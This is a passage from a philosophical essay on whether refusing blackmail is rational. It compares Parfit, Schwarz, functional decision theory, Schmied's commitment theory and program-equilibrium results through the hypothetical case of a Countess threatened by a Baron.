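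But perhaps Tom never considered Joe's disposition, like the man on Parfit's island, who forgot that his slave had changed. In that case, the threat didn't depend on what Joe would do. If Joe knows this, he should shine the shoes under Yudkowsky and Soares's rule. So functional decision theory may also recommend giving in to the threat in Parfit's most famous example against refusing.

The Countess could use the same distinction. Suppose the Baron forgets about her refusal once in a hundred encounters and otherwise leaves her alone. If she refuses even when he has forgotten, she loses 1 on average. If she can recognise a real lapse and pays only in those cases, she loses 0.1. The Baron gains nothing by threatening her deliberately, unless he can convincingly pretend to have forgotten. Parfit's islander doesn't have this option, because Parfit stipulates that any qualified disposition would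 have served him less well. Gauthier had suggested that any qualification might make the disposition less useful.

### Whether being left alone is a result of refusing

Both sides can agree that the Countess does well to become a known refuser, and that once the letter has come, she loses 10 by paying and 100 by refusing. They disagree about whether being left alone still counts as a result of refusing when the Baron has already threatened her.

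Parfit and Schwarz think that once the Baron has written, the benefit of being left alone doesn't count as a reason for his victim to refuse. That benefit would have come from her disposition to refuse, and refusing now can't change the fact that he has written. Yudkowsky and Soares think the benefit does count, because the Baron decided whether to write by predicting the choice she is now making. His decision normally depends on hers, even though he predicted wrongly this time.

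The table gives her average loss on each way of counting, if he wrongly threatens one refuser in a hundred.

| What she counts | Refuse | Pay |
|---|---|---|
| Only what can still happen after the letter | 100 | 10 |
| Everything that depends on a prediction of her choice | 1 | 10 |

Suppose a hundred women in the Countess's position all reason alike. If they would all refuse, one of them gets a letter and loses 100. If they would all pay, they all get letters and lose 1,000 in total. The policy of refusing saves the group 900, but one woman bears the whole loss. If the women were real, her sacrifice would look sensible, at least if she cared about the others. But the Countess is one person who has received one letter, and the other ninety-nine cases are only ways things might have gone. Schwarz would say that she can't benefit from them now. A target who pays only some of the time, as Samin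 proposed, faces the same question whenever the random choice is to refuse.

The disagreement would disappear if the Baron never made mistakes. A woman who was going to refuse would never get a letter, so anyone who got one would in fact pay. That is why Schwarz has to make his blackmailer slightly fallible.

Whether refusing is rational once the threat has been made matters to the Baron only because it may affect what the Countess does. If she agrees with Schwarz and is free to reconsider, she will pay once the letter arrives. If the Baron can foresee that, he will write to her. To be safe, she needs pride, a binding arrangement or something else that keeps her from acting on her own view of what is rational.

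She would therefore be better off believing Gauthier or Yudkowsky, but this doesn't show that they are right. Parfit imagines a demon who rewards people for believing that an act is rational only if the person doing it is called Bertie and wears a pink bow tie. They would benefit from believing this, even though it is false.

### Keeping faith with an earlier self

In *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, Elias Schmied recently suggested a way around the dispute. In his example, a near-perfect predictor threatens to reveal something embarrassing unless you pay $100. Making the threat itself leaves him slightly worse off, and he wouldn't have made it unless he expected you to pay. Everyone agrees that you should bind yourself beforehand to refuse, if you can. Schmied proposes making one general commitment now, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed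 to.

On Schmied's view, if a threat comes, you refuse out of loyalty to the person who made the commitment, and you can admit that paying would be the rational choice. He uses decision theory to study which choices are rational, and "commitment theory" to study how people should make their future selves act irrationally. He thinks his approach leads to the same acts as functional decision theory, without claiming that refusing is rational or that it somehow affects the past.

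Schmied tries the idea on a harsher case, adapted from the philosopher William MacAskill. A predictor, now long dead, has left you two boxes, and you have to take one. You can see that the left box holds a bomb that will burn you to death, while the right one will only cover your living room in glitter. The predictor put the bomb there because he expected you to choose the right box, and his predictions are wrong once in a trillion trillion times. Someone who had committed beforehand to taking the left box would almost certainly have found it empty and avoided hours of cleaning. Schmied's character weeps over the choice for a long time, then calmly takes the left box because he can't bear to betray his past self.

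Schmied leaves open whether real people could do this with their lives at stake. He points out that people bind themselves in small ways, for instance when they decide in the evening to get up early and then do it. Refusing the Baron would be much harder than that, but easier than taking the bomb.

The proposal gives Parfit most of what he wanted, since it separates a useful commitment from a rational act. He would probably still have asked why the Countess should be loyal. Her earlier self made the commitment to avoid losing money to blackmailers, and in this one case paying would serve that aim best. She could keep the commitment anyway because she cares about being the sort of person who does, but then she is much like Schwarz's proud Donald.

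Schmied doesn't fully accept his own compromise. A reader commented that the best decision procedure may not lead to the rational act, and compared this to the difference between judging each act by its results and judging general rules by theirs. Schmied replied that defenders of functional decision theory make a stranger claim, that the act the procedure leads to is itself correct. He added that he thinks they are right but haven't explained why.

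Other philosophers have tried to show that keeping a resolution can be rational in the ordinary sense. Andreou surveys several of their arguments in *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, and some of them hold that it can be rational not to reconsider a decision. For example, the Countess might burn the letter without weighing her options, because she decided long ago never to pay. In 1991 MacIntosh considered a similar suggestion from Gauthier and objected that a country has every reason to think again after an attack, because doing so would prevent pointless harm. The Countess has the same reason to reconsider, since a moment's thought would save her 90.

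## What "rational" means in the argument

To use her exception for irrational blackmailers, the Countess has to decide who counts as irrational. Writers on blackmail use "rational" in at least four ways. They may call a blackmailer rational because:

- he correctly predicts what the target will do;
- he makes the best reply to her, meaning that he takes her tactic as fixed and chooses whatever pays him most against it;
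- he is selective, and threatens her only if she is likely enough to pay;
- he has the best policy, one that does at least as well as any other against everyone he might meet.

Epistemic game theory, which studies what players believe about each other, distinguishes predicting well from choosing the best reply to a prediction. The two are easy to confuse because someone who predicts badly usually chooses badly. *Justifying optimal play via consistency* (2019) describes the field as counting players as rational if they maximise their expected payoff given their beliefs, even if those beliefs are false. Schwarz is stricter, and told a reader of his blog that rational people must also respond adequately to evidence. Suppose the Baron thinks the Countess is 95% likely to pay because a fortune-teller told him so. Threatening her is the best reply given that belief, but Schwarz would presumably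 still call him irrational.

Making the best reply differs from being selective when the blackmailer can gain something besides the target's money. If the Baron wants only the Countess's 10 and would lose 100 by exposing her, his best reply to a known refuser is to leave her alone, as a selective blackmailer would. If exposing her would bring him 110 from other women, his best reply is to threaten her, even though she will certainly not pay.

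### Five blackmailers

The table applies these tests to five men who might threaten the Countess. No policy is best against every possible opponent, as a later example will show, so the last column shows when each man's policy would do well against the people he meets.

| Blackmailer | Predicts correctly | Makes the best reply | Is selective | Does well overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective | Yes | Yes, until someone refuses | Yes | If he can tell refusers from payers |
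| Mistaken | No | Yes, given his beliefs | Yes, given his beliefs | If his mistakes are rare |
| Angry | Perhaps | Only if he enjoys revenge enough | No | If his temper is visible and nearly everyone gives in |
| Example-making | Yes | Yes, counting his other targets | No | If enough people are watching |
| Deliberately committed | Perhaps | Not against a refuser | No | If nearly everyone gives in |

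The selective blackmailer does well on every test, with one qualification. If he threatens a woman who is 95% likely to pay and she refuses, he loses 100 by carrying out the threat and nothing by dropping it, so he is no longer making the best reply if he keeps his word.

The mistaken blackmailer reasons well from a false belief. He thinks the Countess is 95% likely to pay, so he expects to gain 4.5 on average, but he loses 100 because she was always going to refuse. He still profits over time if fewer than one in eleven of the women he threatens refuse. His error doesn't count against the claim that blackmailers leave known refusers alone, because he didn't know she would refuse.

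An angry man may know that the Countess will refuse. If exposing her gives him satisfaction worth 120, he comes out 20 ahead, and revenge is his best reply given what he wants. If the satisfaction is worth only 30 and he exposes her in a rage, he ends up 70 worse off. An outsider sees the same scandal in both cases. He isn't selective in either case, because he doesn't care how likely she is to pay.

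The example-making blackmailer seems irrational to anyone who looks only at his dealings with the Countess, since he gives up 100 for nothing. Ford and Böhme (2019), in *Rationality is Self-Defeating in Permissionless Systems*, describe a similar illusion in cryptocurrencies. They imagine a currency that anyone can join anonymously, whose designers assume that nobody will attack it at a loss. An attacker borrows money, bets in another market that the currency will fall, and then breaks it. His attack looks senseless within the system because he loses money there, but he makes more than that on the bet.

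Ford and Böhme conclude that designers should protect such systems against arbitrary behaviour and stop relying on the attacker's self-interest. If the same advice applied to the Countess, she would have little reason to trust that refusing will deter the Baron. But they call their argument a rough sketch, and they exempt closed groups whose members are identifiable and answerable to the courts. The Countess is closer to the exempt case, because few people know her secret and the Baron probably can't bet on her disgrace. If her family owned a bank with traded shares, he could bet against the shares, and she would have more reason to worry.

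The deliberately committed blackmailer threatens everyone, so he makes a bad reply to each refuser, but his policy can still earn more than a selective one. Suppose that 30 of a hundred women pay anyone who means his threat. Another 65 refuse anyone they could deter and pay anyone they couldn't, regardless of how he came to be that way. The last 5 always refuse. A selective Baron who can tell the women apart collects 300 from the first 30. A committed Baron collects 950 from the 95 who pay him and loses 500 on the 5 who refuse, for a net 450. If 7 women always refused and only 63 paid just those they couldn't deter, he would net 230, less than the selective Baron.

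### Two claims that could both be true

Much of the 2010 disagreement may have arisen because people used different tests of rationality. The person who said the exception would cover any normal blackmailer was probably thinking of blackmailers who misread people and take foolish risks, while the person who answered was thinking only of those who would threaten a target they knew would refuse.

Suppose that 80 of every 100 blackmailers predict or choose badly, but that only 8 of those 80 would threaten a known refuser, and that none of the other 20 would. Most blackmailers are then irrational in this sense, but 92 of every 100 still leave known refusers alone.

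The Countess would lose much more if she confused these groups. If she refuses everyone, the 8 expose her, and she loses 8 per encounter on average. If she pays only those 8, her average loss falls to 0.8. If she pays everyone with poor judgement, the other 72 can collect from her too, and her average loss is 8 again.

Some of the disagreement may still have been about facts. The objector could have meant that nearly all blackmailers threaten known refusers, and no definition can disprove that.

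### Whether the claim is true by definition

If "irrational" means willing to threaten a target who is known to refuse, then rational blackmailers leave known refusers alone by definition. This would be true even if every blackmailer threatened refusers, because none of them would then be rational. The claim therefore doesn't help a target predict whether being known to refuse will prevent threats, just as knowing that honest customers don't steal doesn't help a shopkeeper decide whether to buy a lock.

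It helps to replace "rational" with each of its meanings and see whether the facts could make the claim false:

- "Blackmailers who predict correctly leave known refusers alone" is false as a general rule, since the man who makes examples of people knows that his target will refuse.
- "Blackmailers who make the best reply leave known refusers alone" is true if a failed threat costs them something and they gain nothing elsewhere. It may be false otherwise.
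- "Selective blackmailers leave known refusers alone" is true by definition, because someone who is certain to refuse is never likely enough to pay.
- "Blackmailers with the best policy leave known refusers alone" depends on whom they meet. In the example of the hundred women, the committed Baron did better by threatening everyone, including the 5 who always refused.

The calculation that kept the Baron away from known refusers is still useful because it shows what makes a blackmailer selective, such as a large loss from a failed threat. But the Countess can't use it to work out how many blackmailers are in that position.

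The 2010 answer combined a definition with an empirical claim. The definition is reasonable because it picks out the only people the Countess has reason to pay. The claim that "most normal blackmailers" fall outside it could be false. The kidnapping figures don't support it, since even the highest estimate implied that refusal prevents slightly less than half of kidnappings. However, kidnappers may differ from blackmailers.

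A defender could make this claim true by definition too. If a man threatens a known refuser, the defender could say that he wasn't a normal blackmailer, or that he can't have known she would refuse. Uruguay's guerrillas had good reason to expect a refusal when they seized the British ambassador, but a defender could reply that they still had some hope. To test the claim fairly, one would have to decide beforehand who counts as a normal blackmailer and how sure he must be that his target will refuse.

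### Rational with each other

In *The Blackmail Equation*, Armstrong called his two programs "rational with each other" in the limited sense that each correctly works out what the other will decide. He admitted that they would do badly against other agents.

The programs can fail by running forever. If the Countess's program has no record of its opponent's tactic, it runs the opponent's program to find it. If that program also starts by running hers, neither ever reaches a decision.

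The game theorist Ken Binmore warned in 1987 against treating this kind of success as full rationality. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) quotes his comparison with an "unlucky" bridge expert who usually loses, but explains that his play was correct and would have won if the others had played correctly too. A Countess is in much the same position if she refuses a furious blackmailer and tells her friends that a sensible one would have stayed away.

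A commenter on Armstrong's post argued more generally that a player must do well against all possible opponents, not only rational ones. The opponent might be "a random knot of wires" that responds to the player's program, perhaps by punishing the player for cooperating with rational agents. Nobody could predict its behavior by asking what is in its interest.

The commenter added that an agent can't choose the ideal response to each opponent separately, because there are more possible lists of responses than there are programs. Suppose only three programs existed, and each could either pay or refuse when it met each of the three. There would be eight possible lists of responses, but the three programs could have at most three of them. With infinitely many programs, the lists still outnumber the programs. A program that improves its response to one opponent may therefore have to respond worse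 to another.

The commenter concluded that many games probably have no single best way to play. If so, the Countess may not be able to predict what the Baron will do just from being told that he is "a rational player."

### Why no policy is best against everyone

For any policy, someone could design an opponent that punishes it. Barasz and colleagues prove this for programs that read each other's code and play the prisoner's dilemma once. In this game, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. For any program X, someone could build an opponent that cooperates with every program except X. A program that always defects gets the highest possible payoff against this opponent, while X gets at most the payoff for mutual defection, so X is not the best program to use against it.

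The same construction works for blackmail. Whatever policy the Countess has, we can imagine a Baron who exposes anyone with exactly that policy and leaves everyone else alone. She loses at least 100 but would have lost nothing with any other policy.

We could exclude this contrived Baron by considering only opponents who react to how the Countess behaves, whatever her reasons, but the problem would remain. Barasz and colleagues also studied programs that decide by looking for proofs about how their opponents would behave. If two of these programs ever behave differently, there is a third that cooperates with one of them and defects against the other. TrollBot, for example, cooperates only with programs that it can prove would cooperate with a program that always defects.

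Suppose the Baron is selective and has a friend who dislikes women who stand up to him. The friend exposes any woman who would refuse to pay the Baron and leaves the others alone. The Countess does best against the Baron if she would refuse him, but she does best against the friend if she would pay the Baron, so no policy is best against both men.

| Her response to the Baron | Loss when she meets the Baron | Loss when she meets the friend |
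|---|---|---|
| She would refuse | 0 | 100 |
| She would pay | 10 | 0 |

If more than one in eleven of the men she meets are like the friend, she does better to pay the Baron.

Barasz and colleagues don't expect anything like TrollBot to arise naturally. They are probably right about computer programs, but people sometimes punish someone for refusing a third party. When a negotiator disappeared in Mexico after teaching businessmen how to avoid abduction, many people took the disappearance as a warning from the kidnapping rings.

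*LDT (and everything else) can be irrational*, an online post, gives another proof that doesn't require a spiteful opponent. It uses a game in which two players each name a whole number of dollars, at least $1. If the total is $10 or less, each gets the amount they named, and otherwise both get nothing. One possible player is a rock with "$9" painted on it, so its demand is always $9.

For any agent, there is an opponent against which something else would do better. If the agent always names $1 against the rock, that opponent is a copy of itself. The two copies are in the same position and share at most $10, so each gets at most $5 on average, whereas the rock would get $9 from the same opponent. If the agent sometimes names more than $1 against the rock, that opponent is the rock. The agent gets nothing on those occasions and averages less than $1, whereas a rock marked "$1" would get $1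 every time.

The second case covers Samin's policy of giving in some of the time. Someone who thinks $5 is fair would accept the $9 rock's demand slightly less than five times in nine, and so earn about 55 cents on average. This keeps the rock's average below $5, which discourages anyone from sending it. But if nobody sent it, the player gives up about 45 cents on average without deterring anyone.

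### Whether an unfair opponent counts

Defenders of Yudkowsky and Soares's theory can reply that an agent shouldn't have to do well in unfair situations. A commenter on the post about the rock thought the first case was unfair because the opponent gives in to a real rock but would refuse someone who had decided to become one. The Countess treats blackmailers very similarly, since she pays a man who was always unresponsive but refuses one who made himself unresponsive to get her money. The post's author answered that if playing against an agent is unfair, then the agent itself shouldn't count as fair, and so it can't be called the best of the fair agents.

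Another commenter objected that doing better in one case doesn't make an agent more rational, just as winning the lottery doesn't mean it was rational to buy that ticket. The comparison is fair if the agent can't tell whom it will meet, but it is less convincing here because the author assumes that the agent knows both the game and its opponent.

Fairness is also hard to define without favouring a particular theory. Yudkowsky and Soares count a situation as fair if the outcome depends only on what the agent does, or would do, in that situation. The case of the Baron's friend is unfair by this definition because he responds to what the Countess would do when she met somebody else. Schwarz points out that defenders of causal decision theory could instead call Newcomb's problem unfair, because how much money you get depends partly on what is already in the box. He found no independent standard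 by which functional decision theory always does better in fair situations.

An online post, *Decision Theory Anti-realism*, argues more broadly that there is more than one precise definition of what makes one decision theory better than another. The choice of definition can change what the Countess should do about the Baron.

She could, for example, judge each choice by its worst result. She could lose at most 100 by refusing, but 110 by paying, because the Baron might take her money and expose her anyway. By that standard she should refuse everyone, even an angry man who would certainly have kept quiet for 10.

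Ismail (2019), in *Super-Nash Performance*, proposes a less pessimistic standard, under which players prepare for the worst that others could do to them by changing course for their own profit. If the Countess refuses and the Baron is silent, he would lose 100 by exposing her instead, so she can ignore that possibility. Refusing then costs her nothing, while paying costs her 10. But this standard favours refusal only because it leaves out people who would expose her at a loss to themselves, and those are the people her exception was meant to cover.

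A more practical approach is to look for a policy that does well against likely opponents. Barasz and colleagues think their program PrudentBot is "good enough" in roughly this sense. It cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it and would defect against a program that always defects. This means no opponent can exploit it, and it gains by defecting against a program that cooperates with everyone. It still fails to reach mutual cooperation with some programs that cooperate only after a long chain of reasoning, and Barasz and colleagues leave open whether any useful standard of optimality exists.

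For the Countess, this means estimating how many selective, angry and spiteful men she is likely to meet, so a policy that works in one town may be a bad choice in another.

### When it pays to seem irrational

Seeming irrational can help a blackmailer because it makes his threat believable. The Countess pays once she thinks the Baron is more than 10% likely to carry out his threat.

The Baron may need even less doubt than this if the two deal with each other repeatedly. *Sowing Doubt Optimally in Two-Person Repeated Games* describes a 1994 result by Shalev showing that a player can sometimes raise his guaranteed payoff if his opponent thinks he may have different preferences. The size of the increase doesn't depend on how likely the opponent thinks this is. In a long enough relationship, a faint suspicion that the Baron enjoys ruining people might therefore be as useful to him as a strong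 one.

An irrational agent can be predictable. One of Schwarz's readers suggested that an irrational agent would choose at random, and Schwarz replied that someone who always chose the worst option would be irrational but not random. A blackmailer whose rages are predictable may be more frightening than an unpredictable one, because the Countess can be sure what will happen if she refuses.

Sometimes a stubborn rule is enough, without any sign of madness. An article in the magazine Inference describes "coercive" strategies that Press and Dyson discovered for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. If Bob uses one, Alice gets less than he does however she plays, and anything she does to raise her own score raises his by more. Her best reply gives him more than he would have got if both had always cooperated. Their combined score can't exceed what mutual cooperation would have brought, so she gets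 less than she would have got that way. Bob's refusal to adjust to Alice seems unreasonable, but it works for him only because she makes her best reply to it.

The advantage disappears if the target refuses on principle or sees through the act. The reader who thought an irrational agent would choose at random also suggested that people benefit from others *thinking* they are irrational, even if they aren't. Schwarz agreed that the belief helps, but thought that in a sense it would also be better to have been irrational all along.

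Both have a point about the Baron. If he threatens a hundred women and 95 pay, he keeps 950 if his rage is an act and he drops the other five threats. If the rage is real, he exposes the five and keeps only 450. Acting is better as long as it is equally convincing. But if half of the payers can spot an actor and refuse him, he collects only about 475, and if slightly more can, he would earn more with a real temper.

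In an online discussion, one participant suggested that irrationality can arguably be a big advantage even when other people can predict it. The example was the leader of a nuclear power who would truly be happy to start a world war if the other side didn't back down. The participant then raised doubts about this example. If the other side is certain to back down, the leader never has to start the war, so perhaps the attitude isn't irrational. But if the other side might not back down, the leader may one day have to start the war, so perhaps the attitude isn't an advantage.

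A blackmailer can survive a failed threat, so the gamble may be worth taking. A Baron with a real temper makes money if 95% of women give in, even though he loses 100 whenever one refuses. But profit alone doesn't make him rational. A commenter on the post about the $9 rock pointed out that the rock has no preferences and gains nothing from the money it wins, so calling it more rational than its opponent makes no sense. An angry man does have preferences, but like the rock, he may do well only because of the people he happened to meet.

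A man who only pretends to be furious isn't irrational. One who deliberately binds himself to carry out a threat may have chosen sensibly at the time, and whether it is then rational for him to carry it out is the same question as whether it is rational for the Countess to refuse a threat.

The best evidence of whether a man with a natural temper is rational is what he does when his temper stops making him money. Suppose women begin to refuse him, and he can see in advance which ones will. If he keeps threatening them and losing 100 each time, he is irrational in the sense that matters to the Countess, and he was already irrational when everyone paid him. If he calms down and starts to avoid refusers, refusing can deter him, and she shouldn't pay.
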